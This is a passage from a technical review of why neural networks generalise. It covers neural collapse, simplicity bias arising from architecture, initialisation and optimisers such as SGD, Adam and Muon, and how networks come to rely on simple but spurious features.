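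They then applied t-SNE, an algorithm that maps points into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, to each of the five clusters and divided each cluster's mapped points into two groups. This gave ten reconstructed labels. A linear classifier trained on the original last-layer features with these labels reached over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten true labels. The method requires knowing that each merged class contains two groups, but it uses no labels that distinguish them.

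Finer groups can be recovered after collapse because collapse makes the variation within a class small only relative to the distance between classes. Suppose two merged classes are 10 units apart, and within one of them the dogs and the aeroplanes are 0.1 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variation within the merged class is negligible compared with the distance between merged classes. But the dogs and the aeroplanes are still ten standard deviations apart, so an algorithm that examines one merged class at a time can separate them easily. The difference would disappear only if the collapse were complete. Yang and colleagues still found the two groups after 1,000 epochs.

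This account fits what Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured. Within-class spread fell sharply just before the output, but the separation between subclasses did not fall with it. We would expect this if each class had shrunk as a whole but kept much of its internal arrangement.

The merged CIFAR-10 classes are an easy case, since dogs and aeroplanes have little in common. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100, the clusters were less clear. Crabs overlapped with lobsters. Bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, though both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Merging the 100 classes at random gave much better separation.

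A theoretical analysis, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), suggests why. In its data, the subclasses of a class share one feature, and each also has a feature of its own. With k subclasses, the shared feature appears about k times as often as any one subclass feature, so the neurons that detect it grow about k times as fast. By the end of training on broad labels, the network can barely detect the subclass features. Dogs and aeroplanes have no shared feature of this kind, so a network has to learn to recognise them separately even when they have the same label. Roses and tulips are more likely to share features that are enough to identify a flower.

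Yang and colleagues found the hidden groups in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and some learning rates and levels of weight decay preserved them better than others. They also proved that a small network separates two clusters with the same label, but only under narrow conditions. In their example, 100 training examples would require inputs with roughly 1.8 million dimensions. The proof also uses neurons with a cubic response to weak inputs, similar to those Min and Vidal found to favour individual clusters over class averages. Its loss is linear in the output, so training has no late phase in which the network has already fitted the data. The theorem therefore explains how the groups could form, but not why they would survive collapse.

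### Similarity between classes

Collapse should also erase the similarity between classes. Yang and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class in two, which gave 20 labels. The features first gathered into ten clusters, one for each original class, and only later into 20. Even at the end of training, the two halves of an original class were closer to each other than to other classes.

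Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed the same process in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs contains a unique number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word. The label is one of eight combinations of general colour and shape, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicates that red circles are more like red squares than like blue stars.

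By epoch 30, the features nonetheless reflected how many attributes the inputs shared, almost perfectly in some models. By epoch 10,000, this pattern had weakened, and the eight classes were approaching equal separation. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so the early grouping did not result from having too few dimensions. In Malashin and colleagues' measurements, the match between ImageNet features and WordNet also peaked midway through training.

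Some similarity lasted longer in a more complex language with 16 labels and a tree-like grammar, especially in models with only 8 or 16 features. A model with 8 features cannot collapse fully, because 16 equally separated class means require at least 15 dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the two stages in a much simpler model, which adds up a vector for each word in the input, rescales the sum to length 1 and classifies the result. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first step of gradient descent moves the features towards the similarities in the input, and that the lowest loss requires equally separated classes. Without the rescaling, the model keeps the similarities to the end of training, so a detail of the architecture can determine whether collapse eventually removes them. These models were trained on the same examples thousands of times, while most language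 models are trained on their data at most a few times.

### Language models

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four usual conditions for neural collapse: few classes compared with the number of features, equally common classes, consistent labels, and training until the loss is close to zero. Language models meet none of them. The paper's models chose among 29,233 tokens using at most 1,024 features, which is too few dimensions for all the class means to be equally far apart.

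Ambiguous text also rules out the first property. In the children's stories used as training data, a comma follows the opening "Once upon a time" in about three quarters of cases, while in other contexts a comma may be almost certain. The model can give these contexts different probabilities only if their features differ, so the contexts that precede a comma can't all have their features at one point.

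The models, which had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, still developed some of the properties. In larger and longer-trained models, the variation within a class fell, the class means spread more evenly, and the model's prediction more often matched the class with the nearest mean. The angles between pairs of means did not become more equal, and the output weights did not line up with the means.

These trends accompanied lower validation loss, but a larger model might improve both independently, so Wu and Papyan compared 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. An even spread of class means and agreement with the nearest mean each explained about 49% of the differences in validation loss. Variation within classes explained 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485, which would not be significant after correcting for the seven measures they tested. All 21 models had two layers and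 trained for one epoch, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

The reported decline in variation also depends on the measure. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, whereas the standard measure uses the square. If all the features double in size, the standard ratio stays the same but theirs falls to a quarter. Their class means grew longer with width and training, which may account for part of the decline. Abrahao found that using the fourth power had created a spurious trend with model size in an earlier version of his analysis.

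Abrahao instead divided the total variance of the features into shares, for 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Leaving out GPT-2 XL, which has unusual features, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Different contexts that precede the same token | 79–91% |
| Different tokens in the same broad category | 4–13% |
| Ten broad categories of tokens | 4–12% |

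The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, so larger models were not closer to collapse. Abrahao argues that the variation stores information about the context, and proves that some of it is necessary. Take a category of two tokens, and let q be the average probability of the first. Let I be the amount of information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and let R be the largest allowed distance between their output weights. The variance D of the features within the category then satisfies

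D ≥ 16·q(1 − q)·I / R²

For q = ½, I = 0.5 and R = 2, the variance must be at least 0.5. The bound is loose, since in all 286 pairs of tokens the variance of the difference between the two tokens' outputs exceeded its bound, typically by a factor of 21. Abrahao has not proved a version for larger categories, but in the four models tested, the tokens of a category were further apart on average when the choice between them depended more on context.

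In the artificial languages, broad categories simply faded. In the Pythia models, their share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5–7% by mid-training, but then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The OLMo-2 models followed a similar course.

### New classes and unfamiliar inputs

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves generalisation. In 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, test accuracy was higher at the last epoch than when training error first reached about zero. The median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and for DenseNet on ImageNet accuracy fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. Training longer changes more than the degree of collapse, so these differences can't isolate the effect of collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding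 Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the features of test images do not collapse as those of training images do. Yang and colleagues cite another study that reached the opposite conclusion for both test images and new classes.

Collapse could make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, because they stand out more when each known class occupies a small region. It could also remove distinctions that a new task needs. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to make detection easier and keep those distinctions by using different layers of one network. They trained the encoder, the main part of the network, with an extra loss term that keeps features apart. They placed a projector after the encoder, consisting of two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse.

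They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. To test transfer, they trained a new classifier on the frozen features to recognise the new classes. To test detection, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. In the table, lower variation within classes means stronger collapse, and lower percentages are better.

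| Network | Features from | Variation within classes | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
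| | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Within each modified network, the more collapsed layer was better at detecting unfamiliar images and worse at transfer. But the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 were more collapsed than the corresponding encoders and still accepted more unfamiliar images, so collapse alone does not determine how well a network detects them.

The gain in transfer may also come from a change in normalisation. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using the other images in a training batch, with a method that treats each image separately. When they kept batch normalisation in the modified VGG17, its error on new classes was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's 49.5%. The replacement did weaken the encoder's collapse, but it could also improve transfer because the statistics of the training images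 don't suit images from other datasets.

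## Architecture, initialisation and optimiser as sources of the simplicity bias

Most of the explanations so far attribute the simplicity bias to how gradient descent changes the weights. The bias could also exist before training begins. If most settings of the weights make a network compute a simple function, then almost any method of finding weights that fit the data will tend to find a simple function. The bias would then come mainly from the architecture (the arrangement of the layers and the choice of activation function).

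### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function it produces. Many settings can produce the same function. If the weights are random, the probability of a function is the share of weight space that maps to it.

Even in a single neuron, random weights can produce some functions more often than others. Let the input x be 0 or 1, and let the neuron output 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output for x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and its output for x = 1 on the sign of w + b, so it can compute four functions. If w and b are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and the same variance, all directions in the (w, b) plane are equally likely. The neuron outputs 1 for both inputs in a wedge of 135 degrees, which is 3/8 of the plane, and 0 for both in another wedge of that size. The two functions that distinguish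 the inputs get 45 degrees each, or 1/8 of the plane. Random weights therefore give a constant function three quarters of the time, although only two of the four functions are constant.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured these shares for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. With 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ functions, almost all of which the network can compute. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

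The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (128 · ln 2 · r)

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, whereas a uniform choice would give each about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Even ten billion draws reveal only the most common functions, so the rest of the curve is an extrapolation.

To measure complexity, they listed a function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting string. This measure rises with the number of new patterns that appear as one reads along the string, so 000000… and 010101… both score low. Every function with a high probability had low complexity. This matches a bound from algorithmic information theory,

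P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. The bound applies to many maps that are themselves simple and that send many inputs to the same output. It does not prove that such a map is biased, only that any strong bias must favour simple outputs.

### Why the strength of the bias matters

A simple function can be far more probable than a complex one even if random networks usually compute complex functions, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* finds that, in ordinary networks, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

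A slightly weaker bias would not offset the greater number of complex functions. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), where K is its complexity in bits, the functions with complexity K + 100 would together be 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 times as likely as those with complexity K.

The paper tests this with tanh networks, whose simplicity bias depends on the scale of the random weights. A tanh neuron is nearly linear when its weights are small and behaves almost like a switch when they are large. Ten layers of these switches can turn a small change in the input into a different answer. A ReLU network without bias terms gives the same yes-or-no answers at any weight scale, and in the experiments the simplicity bias of ReLU networks hardly changed with the scale.

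The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half. When the target function was simple, networks with a weight scale of 1 predicted much better than those with a scale of 8. The networks with a scale of 8 usually learned functions more complex than the target, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function at that scale. Both kinds of network predicted poorly on very complex targets.

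The weight scale also changes where training starts, so this comparison alone cannot establish that the random-weight probabilities are responsible. A prediction made without simulating training provides stronger evidence. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, this is about 0.1% with 64 examples. Multiplying this probability of fitting the examples by the random-weight probability of each level of complexity predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well at both weight scales.

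Teney and colleagues attribute untrained networks' bias towards simple functions to components such as the activation function, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations). The bias therefore depends on a network's components and is not inherent to neural networks.

### Searching without gradients

If the map is the main source of the bias, random search should find much the same functions as gradient descent. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

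- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that a network trained by SGD ends with f.
- P_B(f | S) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits S.

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process approximation to estimate P_B, because drawing random weights until they fit thousands of images is impractical. As a network gets wider, its outputs with random weights approach a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that researchers can condition on the training data and then sample.

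In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Its function was defined by its answers to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both a million SGD training runs and a million samples from the Gaussian process. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process samples.

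The two methods showed similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and with several other optimisers, including Adam. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both methods.

The agreement is less surprising because some test images were much harder than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods that tended to make errors on the same images would therefore give similar probabilities to whole sets of answers. The test still rules out the idea that fitting 10,000 images leaves the answers undetermined until SGD selects among them.

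Chiang and colleagues (2023) searched for finite networks with random weights that fit their training data, and found that they also did well on new data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to lack the usual simplicity bias. They conclude that the result depends on how the weights encode functions, not on the shape of the loss.

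Other random-sampling experiments found poor generalisation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the conflicting studies used training sets of different sizes. The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that generalise badly, so SGD is more likely to land on one. Pakman and colleagues estimated these volumes for networks with binary weights, using a sampling method from physics that can reach rare states. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This would explain why SGD looked almost redundant with 10,000 digits, while it may matter a lot when data are scarce.

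### Transformers and MLPs on noisy parities

Architectures also differ in what they learn from the same data. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks of fully connected layers) on parities. In each task, about half of d input bits determined the label, and the network had to learn which ones. Paren made a feature harder to learn by increasing d, and less reliable by flipping some of the labels.

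Transformers and MLPs could both learn a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, although there are 65,536 possible inputs, so they had found the rule and not merely memorised the examples. The transformers did relatively better with noisy labels, because the MLPs often fitted the noise, while the MLPs did relatively better when the labels were clean but there were more bits.

This difference does not come from architecture alone. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs of the same nominal width. Unlike the MLPs, they also trained with weight decay and dropout, which both discourage fitting noise. Paren describes the experiment as a comparison of two kinds of model together with their training settings, rather than of matched architectures.

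The effect of training set size was less expected. With 10,000 training steps, MLPs learned larger parities as the training set grew, while transformers did best with 8,000 examples and worse with more. The table shows transformer accuracy on an 18-bit parity, in per cent.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Steps in proportion to data: training | Steps in proportion to data: test |
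|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

The network memorised the smallest training set. With 80,000 examples, it had not begun to fit its training data after 10,000 steps, but with 100,000 steps it learned the rule perfectly. At 8,000 examples the two budgets are the same, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% gives a rough idea of how much runs vary.

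More steps did not entirely remove the slowdown. On a 22-bit parity, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, even though the larger run took ten times as many steps. The probability of a function under random weights does not measure how long an optimiser needs to reach it, so it cannot explain this kind of failure.

### The effect of finite steps

The optimiser can introduce a bias of its own even when it uses nothing but the gradient. Starting from weights θ, gradient flow on a loss L moves in a time h to approximately

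θ − h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The last term is there because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step of size h uses only the gradient at the start, so it ends at θ − h∇L.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, ask which loss would make gradient flow follow these steps more closely. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the answer is

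L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

The added term cancels the discrepancy, which reduces the error of a single step from order h² to order h³. Gradient descent therefore behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on large gradients, and the penalty grows with the learning rate.

Their example is a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs ab times its input. If the input and the target are both 1, the loss is ½r² with r = 1 − ab, and the modified loss is

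½r²·(1 + (h/2)(a² + b²))

The penalty favours small weights. Gradient flow never changes the difference a² − b², but each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − h²r². From the starting point (2, 0), training ends here:

| Step size h | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 0.49 | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 3.65 |

The larger step leads to smaller weights and a flatter minimum, where the loss rises more slowly if the weights change. But all three endpoints compute the same function. The step size can affect predictions only in models where different minima give different predictions, as in most large networks.

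In such networks, Barrett and Dherin found that higher learning rates led to flatter minima and lower test error. Explicitly adding the gradient penalty to the loss also improved a ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is evidence that the penalty is a cause of the improvement. The theory covers training on the full dataset at every step with a moderate learning rate. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot help training escape a poor local minimum.

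### How long networks remember their starting weights

Das and colleagues found that their image networks reached very different test accuracies depending on the scale of the starting weights. They call this dependence initialisation memory, and also measured how training removes it. Their measure is the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across starting scales. The table gives this gap in percentage points for a nine-layer ResNet.

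| Optimiser | Learning rate | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD | 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients still change by sizeable amounts. Muon, an optimiser that rescales whole matrices of gradients, had a gap of 4.0 points with batches of 128.

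With SGD at the lowest learning rate, training for 5,000 epochs left about the same gap as training for 300. Das and colleagues explain this with the two-weight model. For a learning rate η and batches of b examples, the noise of SGD shrinks the difference a² − b² by an amount proportional to η²/b per step. A weight penalty of strength λ shrinks it in proportion to ηλ, and adaptive optimisers such as Adam shrink it in proportion to η. At η = 0.001, η² is a thousand times smaller than η, so plain SGD shrinks the difference extremely slowly. They use these rates as a guide to the ResNet results and do not present them as a theorem about ResNets.

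Das and colleagues see a tension between their results and the claim that the simplicity bias comes from random weights. Training methods generalised well when they erased the influence of the starting weights, and unreliably when they preserved it. A tuned SGD recipe that erased this influence reached the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

But the gap may come more from how far the weights rotate during training than from the functions the networks start with. These ResNets use batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights just before it, so networks initialised at different scales compute much the same kinds of function. The scale still affects how far each training step rotates the weights. If the weights are 25 times as large, their gradients are 25 times as small, so an SGD step rotates the weight vector by an angle 625 times as small. Adam's steps do not shrink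 with the gradient, so the angle is only about 25 times as small. This explanation fits Carbonnelle's finding that networks whose layers rotate further tend to generalise better.

To derive their bounds on test error, Valle Pérez and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. If it did, the starting scale should hardly affect test accuracy. The results therefore contradict this assumption for SGD at a low learning rate, although it may be a reasonable approximation for other training methods.

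### A straight boundary and a bent one

Adam and gradient descent can also learn different functions. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on three Gaussian clusters in a plane. In one version, the negative class was centred at (−0.375, 0) and the two positive clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses the second. This boundary bends around the negative cluster and, away from the bend, lies close to x₁ = −|x₂|/2.

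Gradient descent turned all the neurons towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0), which gives the straight boundary x₁ = 0. When a neuron responds to both positive clusters, one cluster pulls its weights up and the other pulls them down, so the two pulls nearly cancel. A neuron that points slightly upwards responds to a few more examples from the upper cluster, which leaves a small upward pull, but the pull to the right is much stronger.

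Adam largely removes this difference in size. In its simplest form, without averaging over past steps, it uses only the sign of each gradient. If the gradient calls for a change of (0.5, 0.01), gradient descent moves 50 times as far to the right as upwards, while this form of Adam moves equally far in both directions. The positive neurons end up pointing along (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the negative ones along (−1, 0). With many neurons, the boundary is

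x₁ = −|x₂|/3

which is closer to the best one. Vasudeva and colleagues proved both outcomes for unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the output. Experiments with logistic loss, finite data and the usual averaging gave similar boundaries. The gain in test accuracy was small, at 0.32 percentage points in one experiment and about 0.6 when the positive clusters were closer together.

The differences were much larger on data with spurious features. In one task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner and images of 1 and 2 had a green one, and the colours were swapped at test time. In another task, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always agreed with the label, while the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. For this task, the table gives the accuracy on the worst group, where each group is a combination of digit and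 photograph.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and photograph | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Photograph only, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Digit and photograph, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Even with Adam, the network's predictions mostly matched the digit when the digit and the photograph indicated different classes. Retraining the last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy under both optimisers, so both networks had learned something about the photographs, and the one trained with Adam had learned more. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks for spurious features, two with images and two with text.

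### Learning everything at once

Muon equalises the steps further. It uses the singular value decomposition to split the gradient of each weight matrix into components, as in the example with four animals and plants, and gives every component the same strength. The actual optimiser approximates this and adds momentum. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses an idealised version that is exact and omits momentum.

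In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, the strength of a component in each layer then grows steadily, like t. The network as a whole expresses it with strength t², until this reaches the component's singular value s. Every component grows at the same rate, and the weakest finishes first because it has the least far to go. For the four-item example, the times to half strength are:

| What the component separates | Singular value | Gradient flow | Idealised Muon |
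|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the average item) | 2.65 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Animals from plants | 1.73 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| Canary from salmon, or oak from rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 |

The two optimisers measure time differently, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Idealised Muon finishes learning the narrow distinctions before the broad one, the reverse of gradient flow. The paper proves a similar result for linear self-attention, where idealised Muon trains all the heads together instead of one at a time.

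Learning in stages can help a network find structure that several tasks share. In one experiment, a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output had to learn the same simple mapping for every pairing, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Trained with SGD, the network also got the other 35 right, and its shared hidden layer had a rank of about four, the minimum the mapping requires. Trained with idealised Muon, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest.

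A two-layer transformer behaved similarly when it learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled unseen steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it handled steps of −2 poorly. These tasks are small and deliberately leave out data, so they show that Muon can have this drawback, but not how often it occurs in large models. Batch noise can restore the one-by-one order, yet idealised Muon failed in the pairing experiment even though it trained on batches.

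The study also suggests that simplicity bias does not always make SGD worse on data with spurious features. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape and did better than Muon and Adam on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better than SGD.

This result limits how far the findings of Vasudeva and colleagues generalise but does not contradict their measurements. SGD concentrates on the feature with the strongest signal, which may be reliable or spurious. An optimiser that learns both features at once therefore helps if the spurious one is stronger and hurts if it is weaker. The pixel has a shorter description than the shape of a digit, so description length alone would not have predicted which feature SGD learned.

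### What agreement with random search leaves open

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* separates the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do so better. The comparison with random search mainly answers the first question, by explaining why a network that could have given almost any answers to 100 test images got only about 2% of them wrong. The paper acknowledges that the optimiser adds useful biases, and suggests that learning features, which SGD probably makes possible, helps networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

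When data has spurious features, even close agreement between an optimiser and random search would be weak evidence that they favour the same features. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on test images from the same source as the training images. On the patch task, a network that uses the colour and one that uses the digit could agree on every such image and so count as the same function. SGD and Adam could therefore look identical in this comparison and still differ by 20 percentage points once the colours are swapped. Including swapped images in the test set would show whether random weights that fit the data favour the patch as strongly as SGD does.

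## When the simplest feature is an unreliable one

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when the cow is on a beach. We can't tell from ordinary photographs why the classifier learned to rely on grass. Grass may be simpler than the cow's shape or more common, or the shape may be too hard to learn from the available images. To separate these explanations, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some features are simpler than others.

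### A digit above a photograph

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separates the classes. A five-slab feature puts the classes in five alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Each example in the main dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 is enough to identify its class.

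The randomisation test shows which features a trained network uses by replacing one feature of each test example with the same feature from another example, picked at random. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. The network depends on that feature if performance drops to chance, and ignores it if performance doesn't change.

Scrambling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. Scrambling all 49 slab features changed neither the networks' performance nor their confidence. Even with 249 slabs, a network with 2,000 hidden neurons did not use them. The slabs were not too hard to learn, since networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using them when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature.

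The test gave the same result on images. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard convolutional networks classified the images perfectly by the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. A network trained on only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. In a repetition of the test, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports about 48% accuracy with scrambled digits and at least 99.85% with scrambled photographs.

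Shah and colleagues studied a dataset with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many noise inputs. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained on it comes to rely almost entirely on the linear feature. With d inputs, the network's weights on that feature grow to roughly √d times those on the slab feature, which hardly change from their random starting values. This happens even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear feature, so a preference for large margins can't explain it. The proof covers a short training run in which only the first layer changes.

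The order in which networks learn statistics may explain this. The linear feature has a different average in each class, which a small random neuron can detect immediately. If the bands of the slab feature are symmetrical, its average is the same in both classes, so it gives the neuron almost no initial gradient. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a similar preference occurs in a version of the XOR problem, where the class averages are also equal.

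The bias can lower accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the seven-slab features always did. The networks fitted nearly all of the training data, presumably by memorising the examples that the linear feature got wrong, but reached only about 95% test accuracy. Scrambling showed that they relied on the linear feature alone. A search over four settings of SGD did not improve the result.

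### How one feature starves another

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) describe a mechanism they call gradient starvation. Once a classifier has learned one feature that is enough to classify an example, its error on that example is small, so the example provides little gradient for learning its other features.

A linear classifier with two features and logistic loss shows the effect. Suppose every positive example is (3, 1) and every negative example is (−3, −1). Either feature identifies the class, but one is three times as strong. Let m be the output multiplied by the label, so m = 3w₁ + w₂. Gradient flow gives

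dw₁/dt = 3 / (1 + e^m) and dw₂/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the error, the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. It shrinks as m grows, whichever feature is responsible. If both weights start at zero, the solution is

m + e^m = 1 + 10t

Without the strong feature, the 10 becomes a 1. The table compares how the weak feature's weight grows in the two cases.

| Time t | w₂ without the strong feature | Error | w₂ with the strong feature | Error |
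|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.0010 |

At t = 100, a classifier that learned from both features gives an input containing only the weak one a 67% chance of belonging to the right class. A classifier that learned from the weak feature alone gives it 99%. When the features disagree, as in the input (−3, 1), the first classifier predicts the class indicated by the strong feature with 99.6% confidence.

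The weights in this model always keep the ratio 3 to 1. A hidden layer makes them more unequal, because each weight then grows in proportion to its own size. If each weight is a square and starts at 0.0001, as in the earlier two-weight model, then w₂ is only about 0.002 when w₁ reaches 1, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05.

A network can also learn a rare feature only weakly because a more common one already fits the training examples. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a class in which every example has one feature and 10% also have a second. Neither feature appears in the other class. Training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature. They prove that, under some conditions on the starting weights, the network is then at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare feature.

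They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. It reached 100% accuracy on new images altered in the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The unaltered photographs still showed whiskers and ears, but the network evidently classified them by brightness.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a lazy network with two features of unequal strength, if the examples link the features slightly. A feature's strength depends on both the input and how the network processes it, so a slab feature can be weak for a network even if it separates the classes by a wide gap.

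*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) objects that Pezeshki and colleagues never explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. Their theorem compares final solutions. The two-feature model does show this shrinking, though only in a very simple case. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that the part of the output that comes from spurious features converges much faster than the part from reliable ones.

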